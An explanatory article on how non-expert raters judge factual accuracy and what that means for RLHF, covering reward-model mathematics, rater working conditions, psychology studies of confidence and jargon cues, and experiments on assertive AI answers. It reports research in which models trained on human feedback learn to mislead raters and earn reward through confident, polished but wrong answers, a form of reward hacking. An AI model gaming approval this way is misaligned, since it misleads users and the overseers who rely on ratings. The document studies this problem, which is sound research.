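# How non-expert raters judge factual accuracy, and what this means for training AI on human feedback

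## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to write answers that the second scores highly. Bai, Jones and colleagues expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic, 2022). Tone and clarity fit that description well, but factual accuracy often does not.

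A rater is a person who scores or compares model answers, either for pay or as a user voting on a website. A rater is a non-expert on a question if they lack the knowledge to check the answer, though the same person may be an expert on the next question. Non-expert raters fall back on cues, which are easily seen features such as length, layout or a confident tone. Training on their choices also affects the model's answers to questions that no rater saw.

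### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether quicksort, a common method of sorting lists, stays fast on every long list. Answer A says yes, and that the running time always grows only a little faster than the length of the list. Answer B correctly says that this is usually true, but that the standard version is much slower on some lists, where its running time grows as the square of the length. A rater who has never studied algorithms can judge only the wording, and picks A because it sounds more certain.

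*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the last stage, which involved no human raters, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

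The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A gap of 0 points means a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%.

Training fits the reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. Suppose the untrained model gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5, which means a 38% chance that a rater will choose A. The rater chooses A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so a training step that lowers the loss raises A's score and lowers B's. If 70% of raters would choose A, the loss is smallest when A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than B's. The reward model then fits its data as well as it can,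 even though A is the wrong answer. In practice, few raters see the same pair, so the reward model has to learn what the chosen answers have in common. If raters tend to choose the more confident-sounding answer on many topics, the model will also give higher scores to assertive answers on topics nobody rated.

In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty to discourage the model from drifting far from its earlier, imitation-trained version. The algorithm maximised r − β·log(p_new/p_old), where r is the reward, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_old is the probability under the earlier model, and β was 0.02. The penalty guards against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. But it only measures distance from the earlier model, which may also be wrong about quicksort.

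Developers can also use a reward model without this last stage of training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer with references. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. Writing 64 answers instead of one makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate at least one of them.

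### Correct, approved, predicted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three things that are easy to confuse: R* for whether an answer is correct, R^human for whether a human rater approves it, and R^train for the reward model's score, which is used in training. For answer A about quicksort, R* is low, while R^human and R^train are high.

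Their programming experiment shows how far apart the three can sit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 tests on average. Student raters, in a pilot, wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore built a training reward to imitate them: a program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. This reward was a hand-made rule, where most RLHF uses a learned model, but the ordering is what one would fear: the training signal was a better guide to the raters' opinion than the truth was. (After training, raters accepted wrong answers more often, a result that belongs with the other training experiments.)

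A reward model can predict people's choices well and still judge facts poorly. Bai and colleagues compared their model's predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' choices, and the match was close for the model trained only on helpfulness data. They then tested the model on two answers about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the other, it said it had done the search and gave a fluent account that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win). The model scored the fluent answer much higher. Researchers had written both answers by hand, and Bai and colleagues suspected that such text was too unlike the training data for a fair test. Even so, in all three cases in their evaluation where the model was confidently wrong, it preferred a polished, misleading reply to an honest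 admission.

### Scoring the raters

To establish that a rater is wrong, researchers need gold labels, the verdicts they treat as true. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues took theirs from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The term is used more loosely in the data-labelling industry, where Bai and colleagues describe "golden" labels as the researchers' own careful judgements on a small sample. Because a company checks its workers against these judgements, a rater who knows more than the researcher can fail the check.

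A rater might read ten answers, six correct and four wrong by the gold labels, and say how likely each is to be correct.

| Rater's stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 33% |

If confidence above 50% counts as acceptance, the rater accepts five of the six correct answers and two of the four wrong ones, so seven of the ten verdicts are right. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, is 50%. For training, this rate is often more informative than accuracy, because a model earns reward for each wrong answer the rater accepts.

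Calibration is how closely a rater's confidence matches how often the answers are correct. This rater is overconfident at the high end, where answers given 90% confidence were correct 75% of the time, and too doubtful at the low end. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Of the 24 such pairs here, the correct answer gets more confidence in 13 and ties in seven, so the AUC is 16.5/24, or 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

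A rater can score perfectly on one measure and badly on the others. Six of the ten answers are correct, so a rater who said "60%" to all ten would be perfectly calibrated, but would have an AUC of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 100%.

Most rating projects have no gold labels for open-ended questions, so they report agreement between raters instead of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 73% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more, at 77%. Nakano and colleagues also measured 73% among raters, while Bai and colleagues found only about 63% between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. These figures don't measure accuracy, because two raters who both trust a confident tone can agree on the same wrong answer about quicksort. More useful raters can also have lower agreement scores. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers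 review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics often scored lower on agreement.

### The conditions of rating

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It screened them on four criteria, including skill with sensitive content and agreement with the researchers' rankings. None of the criteria concerned subject knowledge, although about nine in ten of the 19 contractors who answered a survey had a degree. Anthropic spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing because it guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well.

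Raters' time and pay varied considerably. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which paid per task, and Bai and colleagues note that this rewarded quicker conversations. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour, and a comparison took about ten minutes, far longer than is usual for labelling work. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could pay for accuracy, giving raters $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. A company that collects opinions on open-ended answers can't pay this way because it has no answer key.

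Instructions to raters about truthfulness were not always consistent. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness when labelling the training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. In its detailed instructions, Anthropic asked workers to fact-check specific claims and warned them that the model often invented websites. Yet Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred answers with dead links.

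Nakano and colleagues changed the task so that raters judged only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, and did not have to research whether it was true. They explain that checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Judging support is easier and clearer, but they concede that a model can earn reward by picking references that look convincing and leaving out the rest of the evidence. A separate group of raters, who compared WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit, saw no references and were told to use a search engine.

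Sometimes a rater cannot tell which of two answers is better. InstructGPT's contractors could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and the interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the team dropped the ties before training. Bai and colleagues likewise discarded the weakest preferences. Nakano and colleagues kept ties and treated them as a 50% preference, which pulls the two scores together. In all three schemes, the training data would not distinguish a rater who found two answers equally good from one who had no idea. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data with a "None" option, and 20% of the judgements showed no clear preference. Two students chose the same option 59% of the time. When the same students scored each answer separately,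 they disagreed on different pairs, so a good part of the disagreement came from the format of the task.

Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that rates answers from Google's Gemini models, once had instructions to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Android Authority, following a TechCrunch investigation, reported new rules under which they could no longer skip such prompts and had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who could no longer skip a niche cardiology question. Truthfulness is among the things these contractors assess. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, one contractor objected that the change kept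 such prompts from people who knew more. Raters were to add a note when a topic was outside their knowledge. Engadget also reported Google's reply that the ratings do not directly affect its systems. How much harm the rule could do depends on how Google uses the notes and scores.

Workers' own accounts repeatedly describe time pressure. A Guardian report, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater who came to doubt the quality of her work because of tightening constraints. It also mentions a contract worker for the labelling company Appen who warned the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

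### Knowledge, time and care

A rater may accept a wrong answer for lack of knowledge, time or care, and each cause needs a different fix. A rater who lacks time might need an hour to find the error but have only three minutes, so a longer limit helps. A rater who lacks care could find it in the time allowed but doesn't try, perhaps because the pay rewards speed, so bonuses for correct verdicts help. A rater who lacks knowledge would miss the error even with unlimited time, and only a different rater, outside help or an automatic check does much about that.

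Anthropic's crowdworkers probably approved dead links out of haste and indifference, both of which piece-rate pay encourages. Ignorance can't explain it, because trying a link takes seconds and no expertise. The cardiology question, by contrast, is a clear case of missing knowledge.

In many experiments, such as Wen and colleagues', the causes of rater error are harder to separate. Carelessness seems to have been a minor factor there, since correct verdicts earned a bonus and raters of reading questions used their full three minutes. But the passages ran to about 3,700 words (5,000 tokens), which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. They contained everything a rater needed, and people without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so the errors on that task mostly reflect a shortage of time. On the programming task, the raters were students with Python experience who used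 over nine of their ten minutes, and it is much less clear whether another hour would have been enough.

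## How laypeople judge expert claims: studies from psychology

A rater who can't check an answer may still be able to judge whether its author is likely to know. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a modern version in which a novice with no usable opinions on the subject has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

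### Evidence about the expert

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Much of what an expert says is esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The rest is exoteric, meaning that a novice can check it. For example, a rater who has never studied algorithms can't tell whether quicksort slows down badly on some lists, but can check that 1,000 squared is a million.

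Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, other experts' appraisals of them (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

Novices can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because the main premises tend to be ones that only experts can assess. But arguments can still help them indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted, a novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more, even without following the details. Goldman is much more wary of relying on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have that polish too, and it is "not a true indicator of superior expertise".

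The agreement of other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Let H be the disputed claim, and X and Y two experts who believe it. Goldman measures the strength of their joint support with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

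Suppose X believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Learning that X believes H multiplies a novice's odds by 4, which takes the novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If Y also believes H, and is equally reliable and independent of X, the odds are multiplied by 4 again and confidence rises to 94%. If Y simply copies X, confidence stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that this formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it does not hold in general.

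Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now can later become checkable by anyone. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right has good reason to trust that person's next one.

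Almost none of this evidence is available to a rater who sees a single anonymous answer. The rater can't look up the author's credentials, interests or past predictions, and nobody rebuts the answer. Adding a second answer doesn't create a debate, because neither responds to the other. If both come from the same model, even a known track record wouldn't help the rater choose between them. The rater can check the claims that a layperson can verify (Goldman's "exoteric" claims), look for contradictions, and search for other sources if there is time. Beyond that, the rater has to rely mostly on the answer's polish, which Goldman distrusts.

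*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that laypeople can decide between experts by assessing the issue themselves or by assessing how reliable the experts are. Goldman and later writers chose the second approach because experts' training gives them such an advantage over laypeople in assessing the issue. Raters who don't know who made a claim mostly have to assess the issue themselves.

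### Arguments and cues

Two psychological models from around 1980 describe how people respond to persuasive messages. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction but emphasizes simple learned rules, such as "experts are usually right", and allows people to use both kinds of thinking at once. In both models, people weigh arguments closely only when they are motivated and able to.

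Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the role of motivation in 1981. They told students that a university might introduce a compulsory final examination, either the next year or in ten years. The strength of the arguments mattered most to students who might have to sit the exam, while for the others it mattered more whether the proposal came from a high-school class or a national commission on education.

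Bonuses for correct verdicts, like those Wen and colleagues paid, address only raters' motivation. According to these accounts, a conscientious rater who lacks the relevant knowledge will still rely on cues.

### Confidence with and without feedback

A confident manner is the cue that psychologists have studied most directly. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, fairly well calibrated estimates, and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number, but two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one.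 In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

The preference for confident speakers can reverse when people see one make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that errors in testimony hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about them. The British Psychological Society describes one of their experiments, in which two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.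 After two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a valid cue by default, but drop that assumption once they can see how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested both ideas with real incentives. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. More accurate guesses earned more tickets in a prize lottery. Participants believed the adviser had seen a full-body picture, but the adviser was fictional. The experimenters set its confidence (about 95% or about 30%) separately from its accuracy (always right or always wrong in the rounds with feedback).

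In the first study, 184 people estimated weights from ten photographs and learned the true weight after each of the first five. They rated the accurate adviser's credibility higher when the adviser was confident (4.00 on a five-point scale) than when unconfident (3.67), but rated the wrong adviser's lower when confident (2.23) than when unconfident (2.84).

The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants found out if the adviser had been right. Some were told after each round, some were never told, and some could find out in exchange for one lottery ticket, when they could earn at most two per round. Sah and colleagues measured the advice's influence by how far participants moved from their first guess towards it, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption).

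| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, accurate advisers had about as much influence (0.77) as inaccurate ones (0.79). Participants who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time, and they tended to check the wrong advisers: 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence had no effect on people who bought feedback, but among those who didn't, confident advisers had much more influence than unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

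Most people who rate open-ended AI answers are like the no-feedback group, since most projects have no answer key. Raters who can look things up are closer to the third group, because checking takes them time. If they behave the same way, they will check the hesitant answers and accept the assertive ones without checking. The comparison is loose, because the advisers stated their confidence as a percentage, while confidence in a written answer comes across mostly through tone.

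It is less clear who is prone to the confidence heuristic. According to the two-route accounts, people who enjoy effortful thinking should rely on it less. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, those people seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, except where other cues suggested that the situation was predictable. This may be because careful readers also consider how much certainty the subject allows. Doing so takes some knowledge of the subject, which a non-expert rater may not have.

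### Irrelevant science

Technical content that readers can't evaluate can also work as a cue. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The added neuroscience was that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

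All three groups in the study (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not change the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

Later studies mostly support the effect but suggest that it is small. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. The paper also reports a classroom experiment in which 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations on a scale from −2 to 2 between 2008 and 2022. In this experiment, however, adding neuroscience lowered the average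 rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it). The experiment used only the curse-of-knowledge item, and the results varied considerably from year to year.

Väth and colleagues then ran an online study using all 18 original items with 430 people, from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. People at every level rated good explanations above bad ones, but by surprisingly little, and experts did not separate the two significantly more than laypeople did. Expertise therefore seems to have stopped irrelevant neuroscience from raising ratings without making people noticeably better at spotting an empty explanation.

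Other experiments looked for what causes the effect. Brain images were thought to be especially persuasive, but Farah and Hook (2013) found little empirical support for this in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, describe an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings, but adding a brain image did not raise them further. In their own first study, 322 people also found longer explanations more satisfying, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone could not explain the neuroscience effect. Experiments on AI text have found that length matters in AI answers too. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that name more causes or give an empty label to the thing being explained.

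Prior beliefs also affect how people judge expert claims. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound when its result fitted their beliefs and rated the same study poorly when it didn't.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, ran a similar study with mathematics. He used Mechanical Turk to recruit 200 Americans who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one on food-sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper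 on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage of 4.7 points is modest compared with a standard deviation of 21. The effect was significant on its own only in the last two fields, and 16 people are too few to say much about medicine. General research experience did not protect against the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training makes the difference but did not test this directly. If he is right, hiring raters with a degree, as OpenAI mostly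 did for InstructGPT, won't help much when the degree is in another subject.

### Easy and difficult writing

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) found that long words make writing less impressive to readers, so the results on neuroscience and equations don't mean that difficulty impresses people in general. Many writers expect long words to help. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates Oppenheimer surveyed, 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

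In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each judged an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a version in which he had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the versions with every third word replaced averaged −0.17, and those with every word replaced averaged −2.1.

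Using a thesaurus to replace short words with long ones can introduce bad synonyms, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. Readers of a passage by Descartes also rated its author as more intelligent in the simpler of two published translations, whether or not they knew that Descartes wrote it.

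Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers think less of an author when the text lacks fluency, meaning that it is hard to process. A hard-to-read font also lowered ratings of the author's intelligence, from 4.50 to 4.04. When the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, a printer low on toner, the effect reversed and ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0. Readers apparently overcorrected for the bad printing.

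The evidence for each result is fairly weak. The toner experiment had 27 participants, and the F value Oppenheimer reports for the admissions essays (2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The case rests more on the agreement between several different methods. Oppenheimer also warns that the Stanford students were able and willing to make sense of the long words, and other readers might not be.

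None of these experiments directly compared long words with equations, so any explanation for the conflicting results is a guess. A plausible one is that the students could tell that the long words expressed a simple idea, and so blamed the writer for making the text hard to read. Eriksson's readers from the humanities couldn't judge the equation in the same way, and may have assumed that it meant something to people who knew more. The studies also asked different questions, none of which was whether a factual claim was true. Oppenheimer asked about an author's intelligence, Eriksson about the quality of research, and Weisberg and colleagues about how satisfying an explanation was.

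In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople medical arguments in easier or harder wording. Readers of the easier texts found the claims more convincing and were more willing to trust their own judgement rather than defer to an expert. *When science becomes too easy* (2017) found much the same with real articles. Laypeople agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in their verdicts, after reading popular articles than after reading articles written for experts.

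This is a problem for any rating scheme that relies on raters to say when a question is beyond their knowledge, as Google's contractors once could by skipping it. A clear, simple answer to a cardiology question may make a rater feel competent to judge it and therefore see no reason to skip it.

### When a cue is good evidence

Using cues may be reasonable in everyday life. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately broke the link between the cue and the truth, by giving two advisers the same number of correct predictions or by adding a meaningless equation. The results show that people rely on the cue, but not how often it misleads them elsewhere. Sah and colleagues note that earlier studies, which let people express confidence naturally, often found that confidence correlated with accuracy, though sometimes weakly or not at all. Following a confident adviser may have been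 rational in those settings. Oppenheimer cites a study in which students who used more long words had higher test scores, so his readers may have been marking writers down for a feature that goes with ability in real life.

Cue validity is how well a cue separates correct from incorrect answers in a given body of text. Bayes' rule shows what it is worth to a rater:

odds that a polished answer is correct = odds that any answer is correct × (share of correct answers that are polished / share of wrong answers that are polished)

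The fraction in brackets is a likelihood ratio like the one Goldman uses for experts who agree. Suppose half of all answers are correct, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The shares below are invented.

| Who writes polished answers | Correct answers that are polished | Wrong answers that are polished | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a polished answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only people who know the subject | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
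| Many others too, with an editor's help | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Mainly people who don't know the subject | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

In the first row, a rater who accepts every polished answer and rejects the rest does well without knowing anything about the subject. The false positive rate is 10%, 85% of the verdicts are right, and the AUC is 0.85. In the third row, the same rule accepts everything, so the false positive rate is 100% and the AUC is 0.5. A rater who learned the rule in the first setting and applies it in the third will be 89% sure of answers that are right half the time. Tone can work as it does in the last row. If people who understand quicksort mention the lists on which it slows down, and people who don't understand it say that it is always fast, an assertive answer is more likely to be wrong.

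The overall share of correct answers also matters. If only one answer in five is correct, as might happen with very hard questions, a polished answer in the first setting has a 67% chance of being correct, rather than 89%. If nine in ten are correct, a rater in the third setting who trusts every polished answer will usually be right, but only because most answers are correct.

A cue can also become less valid because people rely on it. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour itself, as in courts that hear paid expert witnesses. Once readers reward polish, people who lack knowledge have a reason to acquire polish, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

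A rater can't see this from the texts alone. To estimate either share in the formula, someone has to know which answers were correct. Sah and colleagues' participants could not tell an adviser who was always right from one who was always wrong until they had feedback.

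## Experiments that change the style of AI answers

Most of the psychology experiments used human advisers or text that people had written. Researchers can easily run the same kind of test on the AI answers that raters see, because adding one instruction to a request can make a model's answer more confident or more cautious. If they also have a gold label for each answer, they can check whether a style only makes people believe more of the answers, correct or not, or changes how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

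### Assertive and complex answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, put hidden instructions in front of requests to five models. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for short, simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. Some requests had no added instruction. In total, the models wrote 1,500 product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles.

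Crowdworkers from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, provided 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked which of seven kinds of error it contained, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and his co-authors also checked 300 answers for each type of error and used their own judgments as gold labels.

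| Added instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Less complex | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| More complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters flagged fewer factual errors than the authors did in every style, and the gap depended heavily on tone. In assertive answers, raters flagged about one error for every eleven the authors found. They flagged about one for every five in answers written with no added instruction, and more than one for every two in cautious answers. Raters thought the cautious answers had the most errors and the assertive ones the fewest, but the authors found about twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones.

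The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why the authors found fewer errors in them, but this can't explain why raters found more. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the table leaves refusals out. A bigger weakness is the small number of gold labels. The authors checked 300 answers across five styles, so each of their percentages is based on roughly six to 15 errors, and the ratios could easily change in a larger sample.

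Lack of knowledge explains only some of the misses. Anyone can see whether an answer repeats itself, yet raters flagged repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, compared with 10.5% for the authors. Raters were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median rate of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left very little time to look for seven kinds of error in two answers and research the facts.

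Complexity had no clear effect on raters' factual judgements (5.1% against 4.4%), although the authors found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers. Quality scores were higher for more complex answers (a correlation of 0.53) and more assertive ones (0.68), but neither correlation shows that style caused the higher scores. Raters scored assertiveness by answering "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a persuasive answer is likely to be good in other ways too. They also tended to see simple answers as less assertive, so the experiment could not fully separate complexity from assertiveness.

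Hosking and his co-authors also compared two models. At any given quality score, raters found Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, more assertive than Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality, but Hosking and his co-authors call the evidence preliminary. The models also differ in size, data and maker, and two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

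All five models date from 2023, and the tasks were everyday ones, with no proofs or diagnoses to judge. The authors were careful readers but not specialists in the topics, and they already had a hypothesis about assertiveness when they set the gold labels. Raters would be less likely to notice errors in technical answers, whatever the tone, so assertiveness might have a larger or smaller effect there.

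### What an overall score captures

Most training data contains only an overall preference, without separate marks for errors. In an earlier part of the same project, Hosking and colleagues tested how far overall scores reflect particular faults. They collected 4,440 annotations of 900 texts, some by AI models and some by people. One group of raters marked ten kinds of error, and a different group gave each text a score from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked. A regression then estimated how many points each kind of error costs:

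predicted score = b − (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + … + w₁₀ × error₁₀)

Each error term is 1 if the error is present and 0 if it isn't, and each w is the number of points lost. The method, Lasso, penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusing to answer lost the most points by a wide margin, while factual errors and misreporting of the source material lost far fewer. The other four kinds were the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters ignore harmful content, for example.

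The low weight on factual errors in this regression may not mean that people care little about facts. Crowdworkers flagged the errors, and they agreed with each other least on this kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.94 for refusals). Random mistakes in a predictor shrink its weight. The raters who gave overall scores may also have cared about factual errors but failed to notice them. Under either explanation, a model loses little reward for a factual error during training.

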